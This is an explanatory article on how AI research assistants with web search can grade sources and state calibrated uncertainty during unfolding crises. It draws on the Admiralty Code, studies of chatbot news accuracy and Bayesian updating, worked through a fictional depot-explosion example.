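# Grading sources and stating calibrated uncertainty: how AI research assistants should handle fast-moving crises

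## What an AI research assistant faces while events are still unfolding

An AI research assistant is a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer with sources, as chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok do when they search the web. On settled matters the documents mostly agree, so the assistant mainly has to find them. In the first hours of a war, an attack or a disaster, the documents often conflict. A search then brings up unverified reports, statements by officials with a stake in the matter and pictures of unknown origin, and the quality of the answer depends on how the assistant weighs them. Many of the available methods for weighing such evidence come from intelligence analysts, fact-checkers and forecasters, who worked on this problem long before language models existed.

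*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report, reports that only 10% of people across its markets use chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier. A third of those users ask a chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about click-throughs, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which suggests that fewer than half of users do so regularly. The attraction seems to be speed. In a survey described in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), 64% of respondents gave a faster and easier answer as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% gave more reliable information. People want speed most in an emergency, when the least evidence is available.

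### From search to answer

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. It has no information about later events unless a tool such as web search supplies it when the model answers. In a web search, the system turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves pages and places passages from them in the model's input. The model then selects from the passages, reconciles them and writes a summary. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Mistakes can enter at each step, and early ones are hard to repair because the model can only reconcile what the search retrieved.

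An AI research assistant must first decide whether to search the web. Searching takes time and money, so automated routing decides based on the question's wording and context, using rules that companies do not disclose. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it some hours later, the answer began, "That didn't happen." Wired attributed the error to the model's knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagree in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, they conclude that the earlier error came from the decision not to search. This is a good inference, but they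 could not observe the routing to confirm it.

Whether an assistant searches makes a large difference to its accuracy. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. On the questions about the United States and Canada, the models answered 89–97% correctly with search on and 51–61% with search off. Guessing among the five options would have given 20%. So a model working from old knowledge alone is right more often than not, at least in this format, and a user who has seen it answer well has little reason to suspect that it didn't search.

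Suzgun and colleagues classified the 1,497 errors in their test and traced most of them to what the search returned. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found nothing relevant, or too little. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic but with different details, and the model had accurately repeated what that page said. One question was about the share of Indian sailors in the world's merchant fleet. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the search ranked English-language maritime pages higher, and those gave 10–12%.

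Documents can also be missing because their publishers block AI companies' access. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages, and three of the six chatbots cited it in fewer than 1% of their answers, relying on other outlets' accounts instead. That often works for a widely covered story, but it is more worrying early in a crisis, when the assistant may be unable to read the only outlet with a reporter at the scene.

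These percentages are tentative because the three language models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. The test also treated the BBC's article as the truth. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it leaves out the error that matters most in a crisis, where the assistant finds the right article, reads it correctly and repeats a claim that later proves false.

Once the pages are in hand, the model can still mishandle them. In 8.2% of the errors it had overridden the retrieved text with its own prior beliefs, and in 1.5% it had lost a qualifier, turning something "proposed" into something "enacted". The second figure probably understates the problem. Multiple-choice questions about names and numbers give a missing "reportedly" few chances to do damage, whereas free-form answers give it many. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised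 a study in which journalists read more than 3,000 free-form answers to news questions, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) puts the share with a significant issue at almost half. The examples in a companion volume, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), give a better idea of what goes wrong:

- **Stale knowledge.** In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although Francis had died and the page it cited named the successor, Leo XIV.
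- **Outdated documents.** Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford on the strength of a BBC page from 2006.
- **Lost attribution.** Copilot gave the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as plain fact, although several economists had refuted it.
- **Wrong credit.** Perplexity attributed to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF articles that came almost entirely from news agencies.
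- **Silence read as denial.** Perplexity found nothing about an alleged incident on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the incident had not happened.

Wrong credit, which looks like the mildest of these errors, can make an assistant overcount its sources. If two outlets carry the same agency dispatch and the assistant drops the agency's name, it will count one piece of reporting as two. Mistaking silence for denial is a particular risk at night or in a remote place, where hours may pass before anyone publishes anything.

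The last step is wording the answer. Perplexity's answer about Maduro was technically accurate in part, because it was dated "as of late 2025", but it also attributed any "sensational claims" the user might have seen to misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The Tow Center researchers object that such an answer can persuade users who had the facts right that someone has manipulated them. Perplexity could have used the same evidence to say only that it had found no report later than 2025, which would have done far less harm.

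A user's question can itself contain a false claim. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots noticed when a question about a real news event had one detail changed. Of the four models tested this way, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting it, accepted it 20% of the time. The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. But people in a crisis do ask questions like "why did they bomb the school?" well before anyone has established who was responsible or whether the cause was a bomb.

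### The first hours of a crisis

At the start of an event, only a few people have direct knowledge of it: those on the spot, rescue crews, perhaps radar or satellite operators, and whoever caused it. Nearly everyone else is repeating them. A single post can appear on dozens of sites within an hour, and a search engine will return the copies, often without the original. Two reports are independent if their writers gathered the information separately. Early on, there may be forty reports but only one or two independent ones, so the number of pages measures only how widely a claim has spread. The people with direct knowledge also tend to have a stake in what others believe. A government may want to hide a failure of its air defences or blame an enemy, and a company may want to avoid liability.

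Images and video can also mislead. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, found that much of the viral imagery was either AI-generated or old footage presented as new. But an assistant would also be wrong to distrust all early footage. On the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed 160 children and five staff members. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, describes how people posting online then dismissed real footage from the school as recycled material from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

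Many users of the social network X asked its built-in assistant, Grok, to settle such disputes. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) documents replies that gave the wrong time or place for footage and confused real scenes with AI-generated ones. Grok's answer could also change with the language of the question. ASL19 worked from examples, so its review shows that these failures happen but not how often.

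Corrections are published constantly, but an assistant's answers do not always reflect them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims in circulation, before and after publishing its own articles on them, and multiple models repeated misinformation at both stages. Waiting for a published correction is therefore only a partial remedy, since the assistant must also find the correction and prefer it to the older and more numerous pages it corrects.

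Some users will act on what they read. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami alerts around the ocean, and AI-generated videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*). Authorities issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), Grok then repeatedly told users that the warning was over. One reply said it had been cancelled at 3:23 p.m. and added, "Hawaii is safe." The waves reached the islands that evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. Within minutes of the false reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way.

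The tsunami passed without major damage. It was an easy test for an AI assistant because one public body, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, had the authority to decide whether a warning was in force, published its decision and had no motive to mislead anyone. An assistant only had to find the latest bulletin and say when it was issued. Questions about who fired on whom can seldom be settled by checking a source like this.

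### The depot explosion

In a fictional case, a fuel depot explodes shortly after two in the morning in the harbour of a country that is in an armed conflict with its neighbour. Within an hour, three news sites report in similar wording that a missile hit the depot, and none of them names a witness. The country's defence ministry denies that a missile was involved and calls the explosion an accident. A short video on social media shows a streak of light crossing a dark sky, followed by a fireball, but it has no date or location, and nobody knows who filmed it. A hospital employee tells a local reporter that four people have died, while the port authority puts the number at eleven and a widely shared post puts it at more than thirty. At four in the morning, a user asks an AI research assistant whether a missile hit the depot.

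A *claim* is a statement about the event that is either true or false, such as "a missile caused the explosion". A *source* is the person or organisation that asserts it, and a *report* is one publication or message in which a source does so. The three news sites have made three reports of one claim, and the ministry has made one report that the claim is false. It helps to word claims narrowly. "A missile hit the depot", "a missile caused the explosion" and "the neighbouring country fired a missile" are different claims, and the first could be false while the third is true. If air defences shot down a missile and burning debris fell on the tanks, both the ministry and the news sites could later say they had been right.

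The *probability* of a claim is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, for how likely the claim is to be true given the evidence so far. It changes as reports come in, even though whatever happened at the depot has already happened. The usual starting point is the *base rate*, which is how often similar claims are true, before considering the current reports. Deciding which claims count as similar takes judgement. Fuel depots in peaceful countries explode mostly by accident, but the share of explosions caused by attacks is surely higher for depots within range of an enemy in wartime. Two careful analysts could choose different comparison groups and start with quite different probabilities.

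### Three questions that people run together

*Source reliability* is how often a source's past reports have turned out to be true, and an assistant could in principle have known it before the depot exploded. *Information credibility* is how likely a particular report is to be true given everything else that is known, including how the source could have learned it. Intelligence services grade the two separately using the Admiralty Code, which has a letter for the source's reliability and a digit for the information's credibility.

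A reliable source can report a doubtful claim, and an unknown source can report a credible one. Suppose that one of the three news sites has an excellent record but took its claim about a missile from an anonymous post. The site is still reliable, but its report is worth little more than the post. The account that uploaded the video may have no record. If the footage shows the harbour's recognisable cranes and the burning tanks match the depot's layout, the claim that it was filmed there becomes quite credible, whoever posted it, although the streak of light would still be unidentified.

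A third question is how sure the assistant should sound, which a good source alone does not settle. It depends on how probable the claim is given all the available reports, and on how solid the basis for that probability is. If the missile claim has about even odds of being true, an assistant that writes "a missile hit the depot" and links to a respected news site misleads the user, even though it has cited its source correctly. The assistant's confidence should also vary between claims in the same answer. At four in the morning, it is practically certain that the depot exploded, but the cause is in dispute and the death toll will probably change within hours.

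## How intelligence services grade sources, and how well the grades work

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty Code during the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, an officer in the division, credited the code to its director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted it for raw reports such as informants' messages and intercepted signals. The officer who receives a report assigns both grades, and an analyst elsewhere, who has often never dealt with the source, uses them to decide how much weight to give the report.

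| Letter | Reliability of the source | Digit | Credibility of the information (NATO, 2016) | The same digit in the US Army's 1971 manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful | Doubtfully true |
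| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Truth cannot be judged |

A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true. Under a 2003 NATO standard, the letter depends on the source's past record. An A source is "tried and trusted", and an E source has "proved unworthy of any confidence". The digit depends on how the report compares with other information. Officers should give a 1 only if they are certain that the report comes from a different source than the existing information on the subject. They should give a 2 if they cannot guarantee this but earlier reports still make the claim likely. A 5 is for information that contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from the target's usual behavior.

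Officers must choose the letter and the digit independently, so a source's good record should not improve the digit, and an implausible report should not lower the letter. Otherwise an analyst who reads both grades will count the source's record twice.

F and 6 are outside the ranking, so neither is a bad mark. F means the service has never used the source before, and 6 means nothing is yet known that the report can be compared with. Most eyewitness accounts in a crisis start at F6 or close to it, because the witness has no record of reporting and nobody else has yet described the event.

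In the depot case, the account that posted the video starts at F. The claim that a missile hit the depot should probably be graded 3 rather than 6, because the country is at war and a fuel depot is an obvious target. The digit can change within an hour. If someone across the harbour turns out to have filmed the same streak of light, the claim that something flew towards the depot moves up to 2 or even 1. The letter changes much more slowly, because one true report is little evidence that a source is reliable.

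### Police grades and written descriptions

British police forces use a simpler scale for sources. The form in the College of Policing's *Intelligence report example (Appendix A)* (2026) has three options: reliable, untested and not reliable. It is part of the 3x5x2 system, which has three grades for the source, five for the information and two codes for how others may handle it. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report* also covers older records that use a previous 5x5x5 system. "Untested" is the middle grade, which seems a better place for an unknown source than the bottom of the list. The five information grades mostly record whether the source knows something first-hand or from somebody else. The Admiralty Code doesn't record this, although it matters a great deal in a crisis. For example, the hospital employee who counted four dead at the depot may have seen the bodies arrive,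 while whoever posted "more than thirty" may have seen nothing.

American analysts have to describe their sources in words when they write a finished assessment. The rules are in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the 2007 version as requiring "consistent and structured sourcing information" for every significant report behind a judgement. The Federation dates the current version to January 2015. A companion ODNI directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, lists what a description can cover, including the information's accuracy, completeness and age, possible deception, and the source's access, motives and expertise.

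A description of the source takes longer to write than "F3", but it gives the reader reasons to trust or doubt the report. If the source is "a hospital employee who saw casualties arrive at one hospital", the reader can see why a count of four deaths could be honest and still be too low.

ODNI has a separate standard for public material, ICS 206-01, which it issued in 2017 and updated in December 2024. Jason Barrett, the official in charge, described the 2024 version as the first of several updates, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*. The older directives applied to public material too, but Pangea Research notes that they did not tell analysts how to cite a social media post or document their use of an AI tool. ICS 206-01 covers both. It also covers preserving cited material, which is useful in a crisis because people often delete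 or edit posts within hours.

However, written standards do not make assessors agree. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had people rate hypothetical intelligence products against the US analytic standards, which include describing sources properly. Individual raters were inconsistent despite training. Combined ratings were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend using groups of at least three raters.

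### How officers assign the grades

In practice, officers usually give a report a letter and a digit of the same rank, such as B2. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of the grades on short field reports in a US Army exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching pair (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), 80% were graded either A1 or B2, and 74% were graded B2.

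These figures do not prove that the officers were careless, because reliable sources do send more true reports. Samet points out that when an officer knows only who sent a report, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. The exercise may also have contained mostly good reports. But the digit adds information only when it differs from the letter, as when a good source passes on something doubtful or a poor source reports something that others have confirmed. At most 13% of the graded reports showed such a difference.

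Irwin and Mandel (2019), quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, offer a less flattering explanation. They call B2 the "accountability sweet spot" because it presents a report as valuable without sounding overconfident. An officer who writes B2 risks little blame whether the report turns out to be right or wrong. Officers' choice of letter also seems to influence their choice of digit. Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) found signs of this, and Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, connect it with the matching pairs.

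The digit also seems to be the harder grade to get right. Baker and Mace later asked officers on an intelligence course to grade reports for which the instructors had set answers. By Samet's account, the officers differed from the instructors about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% on the digit. A flow chart of simple questions did not help, perhaps because the digit requires an officer to compare a report with everything else known about the subject, which a flow chart cannot supply.

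### What readers take the grades to mean

Samet studied the other end of the process, where an analyst reads the grades. The participants were 37 US Army captains who were about to finish a course for military intelligence officers. They took the main tests twice, two weeks apart, with the manual's section on grading in front of them. In one test, each officer imagined a report that the officer's own camp would come under attack the next day, and gave the probability of the attack for each combination from A1 to E5. These are the averages for nine of the 25 combinations:

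| | Source A (completely reliable) | Source C (fairly reliable) | Source E (unreliable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed by other sources) | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 (improbable) | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The digit had much more influence than the letter. Going from 1 to 5 lowered the probability by 61 percentage points on average, while going from A to E lowered it by 28. The officers trusted a confirmed report from an unreliable source about as much as a "possibly true" report from a completely reliable one. That is reasonable if the confirmation is genuine, because once other people have established a claim independently, it hardly matters that an unreliable source also asserts it.

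The officers disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. When they saw a letter without a digit, they gave A an average of 86% and B an average of 73%, but their readings of D, "not usually reliable", ranged from 15% to 70%. An officer who answers 70% expects a D source to be right most of the time, which seems to contradict the label. Readings of "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" each ranged from 40% to 80%.

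The officers agreed much more on the order of the grades. Samet compared each pair of officers' rankings of the 25 combinations and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. A reader can therefore tell from the code which of two reports the grader thought better, but can't tell much about how likely either is to be true.

Officers also contradicted themselves. In another test, they had two reports with different grades, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and chose the likelier attack. Samet compared these choices with the probabilities that the same officers gave to the grades. According to Kelly and colleagues, in about a third of cases the officer had given both grades the same probability or had given a higher probability to the grade of the report they didn't choose.

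Most of the officers did not treat the two grades as independent. Samet asked them to imagine that a computer fault had deleted one grade from a report, and to estimate the probability of each possible value for the missing grade. Ten of the 37 treated the remaining grade as no guide to the missing one, in line with the manual. The other 27 expected the two grades to match. At the end of the experiment, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

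The same test suggests that people read F as a bad grade. For a report from an F source, the 27 officers gave a missing digit a 21% chance of being 5 and a 9% chance of being 1, after Samet scaled their answers to add up to 100%. This may be partly realistic, since reports from strangers are harder to confirm. But the officers also seem to have treated "cannot be judged" as close to "unreliable", which in a crisis would mean marking down nearly every witness.

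Samet's results show what the grades meant to 37 officers, but not how often reports with each grade prove true, which an analyst would most like to know.

### Grades that do not match

People seem to find a grade like A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, harder to interpret than A1. In two small experiments with 57 participants in all, Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked how likely a report with a given code was to be accurate, and later asked again. Participants' answers were more consistent for matching codes such as A1 and E5 than for mismatched ones such as A5 and E1.

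Kelly and colleagues, who included three of the four earlier authors, concluded that the scoring method probably produced this result. People give A1 a probability near 100% and E5 one near 0%, but they give A5 and E1 probabilities nearer the middle. The 2023 scoring rule tended to give a lower error to two answers near either end of the scale than to two near the middle. Matching codes could therefore look more consistent even if people found them no easier to interpret.

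The new study instead used a rule that mildly penalises answers near the ends of the scale. In the study, 74 intelligence analysts from Canada and the United Kingdom and 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States rated how accurate and informative a report with a given code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered each question twice. In both groups, answers were most consistent for partly mismatched codes such as A3 and C1. The analysts' answers were least consistent for matching codes. Under the new rule, the average error in the 2023 data was 0.20 for partly mismatched codes, 0.23 for fully mismatched codes and 0.30 for matching codes, so the advantage of matching codes disappeared.

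This result does not show that mismatched grades are easy to read. The new rule counts against extreme answers, which may partly explain the poor result for A1 and E5. A fairer test compares A5 and E1 with C3, a matching code that also gets answers near the middle. In the 2023 data, people were somewhat more consistent on C3 than on either mismatched code, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

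The new study also leaves it unclear how much more the digit matters than the letter. The analysts, like Samet's officers, thought an E1 report more likely to be accurate than an A5 report. But they rated A3 and C1 about equally accurate, and did the same for C5 and E3. Members of the public showed no clear preference in any of the three comparisons. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, the analysts, at least, gave the letter more weight.

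Kelly and colleagues suggest that Samet's officers may have relied on the digit because they were judging a concrete report, of an attack on a camp. The labels may also have contributed. Samet's officers read that a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", while the later participants read that it meant "completely credible", and confirmation is a better reason to disregard a source's poor record.

Analysts and members of the public gave broadly similar ratings, so formal training does not seem to change much. However, only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the two scales, and participants graded codes with no report attached. An analyst who works with informants every day might do better.

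### What a letter and a digit leave out

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. "Usually reliable" does not specify a frequency, and analysts can also disagree about what reliability measures. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, observe that one analyst may treat it as the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and another as the probability of the claim given the evidence. These can be very different numbers. Suppose the defence ministry in the depot case denies every strike, real or not. If no missile hit the depot, the ministry was certain to deny a strike, but its denial gives no information about whether there was one.

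The digits also combine two different things. An officer chooses between 1 and 2 by considering how many sources there are and whether they are independent, and among 3, 4 and 5 by considering how well the report fits what the service already believes. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that one scale cannot represent both properly, because agreement between independent sources is new evidence, while a claim's fit with earlier knowledge is how probable it was beforehand. Samet questioned whether a 1 always implies greater accuracy than a 2, since a few sources may confirm each other in something highly improbable.

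In a crisis, this confusion can lead analysts to doubt accurate reports or trust unconfirmed ones. The first accurate report of a surprise attack almost inevitably contradicts the enemy's usual behaviour, so an officer who follows the definitions may give it a 5. In 1973, Israeli intelligence disregarded human sources who had warned of Egypt's plan to attack. The opposite mistake is to treat repetition as confirmation. Three news sites have reported a missile strike on the depot in similar wording, and a hurried analyst might give the claim a 1. But a 1 requires certainty that the sources are independent, and the similar wording suggests they are not.

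The code also does not account for deception. An adversary can supply true but unimportant reports through one source until the source earns an A, and then pass on a single damaging lie. Kelly and colleagues mention Icard's alternative, which would classify a source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and its content as true, indeterminate or false. An analyst could then record a suspicion that a source was lying, but would still need some reason to suspect it.

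Another weakness is that each source gets one letter for all subjects. Irwin and Mandel (2019) point out that reliability can vary dramatically with the kind of information and the circumstances. The defence ministry in the depot case might deserve a B for announcements of road closures and a D for statements about whether its air defences failed. Separate letters for each subject would be more accurate, but each would depend on fewer past reports. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that most human sources already have too few past reports to calculate a meaningful frequency.

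With second-hand reports, it is also unclear whose reliability the letter should describe. *From Unreliable Sources* recommends tracing a report back to its origin and multiplying the reliability of each step. If one source preserves 50% of the information and the next preserves 90% of what it receives, 45% of the original remains. The calculation is probably too precise for real use, since nobody can measure those percentages for an anonymous post, but it correctly implies that a report is no more reliable than its least reliable step.

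### One probability or two grades

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true. The analyst would estimate it from everything available, including the source's record, confirming and conflicting reports, and the time and place. The service would still keep a record of each source's reliability, perhaps separately for each subject, but mainly to help it manage its sources. NATO military analysts had made a similar case in 1970, arguing that numbers work across languages and can go directly into a computer. Irwin and Mandel also favour a numerical estimate, along with a list of questions for analysts to ask about the source and the information.

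The main advantage of a number is that it can be checked. If an analyst gives many reports a 70% chance of being true, about 70% of them should turn out to be true. Nobody can test "B2" this way without first deciding what it means. Samet expected analysts to find giving such numbers difficult and to need training with feedback on their results. In his survey, 21 of the 37 officers supported a single scale, and when he asked what form it should take, 18 wanted both words and numbers.

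The best argument for keeping two grades comes from probability theory. *From Unreliable Sources* treats the digit as the probability of the claim before the new report, and the letter as the probability that the source would make the report if the claim were true. An analyst needs both to calculate how probable the claim is after the report. Intelligence services have made serious mistakes by neglecting one or the other. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without properly considering how implausible the claim was. In 1973 the Israelis made the reverse mistake, relying on their earlier beliefs and neglecting new reports. If analysts had recorded only a final number, it would have been hard to tell from the files which mistake they were making.

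A single number can also cause double counting. Suppose an analyst gives each of the three news reports about the depot a 70% chance of being true, partly because the other two agree with it. A colleague who treats the three numbers as independent evidence will count that agreement again. If one source is later found to have invented its story, nobody can tell how much of the 70% depended on that source.

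However, the probability argument requires knowing how likely the source would be to make this particular report if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The Admiralty Code gives neither probability. The letter describes how often the source has been right in general, and the digit already includes other people's reports. So the argument supports keeping two separate judgements, but not these particular scales.

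It seems best to keep the judgements separate while working and give the reader one probability at the end. Kelly and colleagues offer some indirect support for the final probability. Of the qualities their participants rated, only accuracy consistently predicted whether they would use a report, whatever its grades. If people act on accuracy, an explicit estimate of it is more useful than two grades they must combine themselves.

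### What an AI research assistant can use

An AI research assistant can use most of this procedure. For each report, it can trace the claim to the earliest source it can find, assess that source, and then assess the claim against other evidence. It should record the two assessments separately in its notes, with a reason for each. In the answer, a short description in the style of ICD 206 is better than a code, because few users will know what F3 means and even trained officers disagree about it. For the depot video, the assistant might write that an unknown account posted it, that nobody has confirmed where or when it was filmed, and that it shows a streak of light before the fireball.

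Combining several gradings might also help, as it did for Marcoci and colleagues. But their raters were different people. Three runs of the same language model are likely to share the same mistakes, so agreement among them should count for less.

The assistant has no track record to consult for most of the accounts it meets. An intelligence officer may have dealt with an informant for years and can ask follow-up questions, while the assistant usually has only a name, a post and perhaps a profile. It can better judge news agencies, government bodies and well-known organisations, because they have published a great deal that others have checked, although this record rarely shows how often they were right on a given subject.

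The details of a Twitter account and its posts may help detect automated accounts, but they are a poor substitute for a record of true and false reports. Pichon and colleagues (2014) proposed grading posts by signs such as the number of followers, how often the account posts, the kind of profile picture and the number of grammatical mistakes. *From Unreliable Sources* objects that an articulate and popular conspiracy theorist would get a high grade. The method would also penalise a frightened witness who has twelve followers and types badly. If an assistant has no record of a source's past reports, it should grade the source F (reliability cannot be judged) and should not treat that grade as equivalent to E (unreliable).

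The company that runs an assistant could keep a record, by subject, of which sources' claims later proved true, much as Samet proposed for the Army. This would help the assistant grade ministries, news agencies and accounts that comment on every crisis, but not a first-time poster such as a harbour worker who has just seen the depot explode. The company would also need to watch for sources that build up trust in order to abuse it.

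## How to turn several reports into one probability

After grading each report separately, an AI research assistant still has to combine them. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article from the CIA, explains the rule with three letters:

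R = P × L

P is the *prior odds*, the odds before the latest report. L is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of receiving that report if the claim is true divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. R is the *revised odds*. To turn odds into a probability, you divide the odds by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the report was equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the odds stay the same. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. When another report arrives, the revised odds become the prior odds.

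### Reliability is not the probability of the claim

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no. It will assert 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose it reports a kind of claim that is true only 2% of the time. Among 1,000 such claims, 20 are true, and the source will assert 16 of them. It will also assert 196 of the 980 false ones. Only 16 of its 212 assertions are true, so the reported claim has a probability of about 7.5%.

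For likely claims, the difference goes the other way. If 90% of similar claims are true, a report from the same source raises the probability to about 97%. A claim resting on a single source can therefore be more probable than the source is reliable, contrary to what the philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues in *From Unreliable Sources*.

### The depot reports

We assume a prior probability of 0.2 that a missile caused the explosion at the depot. We also assume that each news site would report a missile with probability 0.6 if there was one, since it might miss the story or wait for confirmation, and with probability 0.15 if there wasn't, since witnesses make mistakes and rumours spread. Each report of a missile therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.15, or 4.

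- After one report, the odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 0.50.
- After two independent reports, they are 1 × 4 = 4, or 0.80.
- After three, they are 4 × 4 = 16, or 0.94.

If the second and third sites copied the first, they would have published the same thing whether or not there was a missile. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 0.50.

Usually the assistant can't tell whether a report is a copy. Suppose that each later site has a 50% chance of copying the first, and that a site that copies is certain to repeat the claim. The probability that a later site reports a missile is then

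- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if there was a missile, and
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 if there wasn't.

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.80/0.575, or about 1.39. Two such reports multiply the odds by about 1.94, so three reports in all give a probability of about 0.66.

Averaging the ratios for a copy and an independent report, 1 and 4, gives 2.5, which is too high. Copiers always publish and independent sites often don't, so a report that has appeared is more likely than not to be a copy. The 50% chance of copying in this calculation applies before the site publishes anything. If the assistant has already read the second report and then thinks it equally likely to be a copy or independent, it should average the two resulting probabilities, 0.50 and 0.80. That gives 0.65 after two reports, compared with 0.58 when the 50% applies before publication.

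The calculation also goes wrong when there are many reports. At 1.39 each, 39 later reports would raise the odds to almost 400,000 to one, although all of them might come from one anonymous post. The problem is the assumption that each site decides separately whether to copy. The result is very different if there is a single 50% chance that all the later sites worked from the first:

| Reports | All independent | Separate 50% chance that each later report is a copy | Single 50% chance that all later reports are copies | All later reports are copies |
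|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 40 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the fourth column, extra reports eventually lower the probability. If forty independent sites each had only a 0.6 chance of reporting a missile, it is very unlikely that all of them would report it, so their unanimity is evidence of copying.

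### What counts as independent

The multiplication is valid if one site's report makes another's neither more nor less likely once we know whether there was a missile. Shogenji (2007), quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, defines independence this way. Tucker thinks this definition is too strict, because one report can prompt another without supplying its content. If a reporter sees the first site's alert, drives to the harbour and interviews a new witness, the second report exists because of the first but still adds evidence. Tucker's test is whether information passed between the sources. This seems more useful for an assistant, which can often see where a report got its content.

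Sources can also share a weakness without copying each other. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, studied how people handle this, using a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random, as if tossing a coin. The reader doesn't know which kind the source is, so revises their beliefs about both the claim and the source. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.3 and the source has an even chance of being reliable. One report raises the claim's probability to 0.56 but lowers the chance that the source is reliable to 0.38, because an unreliable source is more likely than a reliable one to report an unlikely claim. If two more independent sources agree, the claim's probability rises to 0.92 and the chance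 that the first source is reliable rises to 0.61.

In the first experiment, 100 participants read that three economists had each predicted a stock market crash. As in the model, participants trusted the first economist less after the prediction and more once the others agreed. When they then learned that all three had studied at the same school, their belief in the crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a bad reputation. A second experiment found that people also adjusted sensibly when they didn't know how good the school was. So people seem to understand that sources can be dependent when someone points it out, but in a crisis they usually have to discover this themselves.

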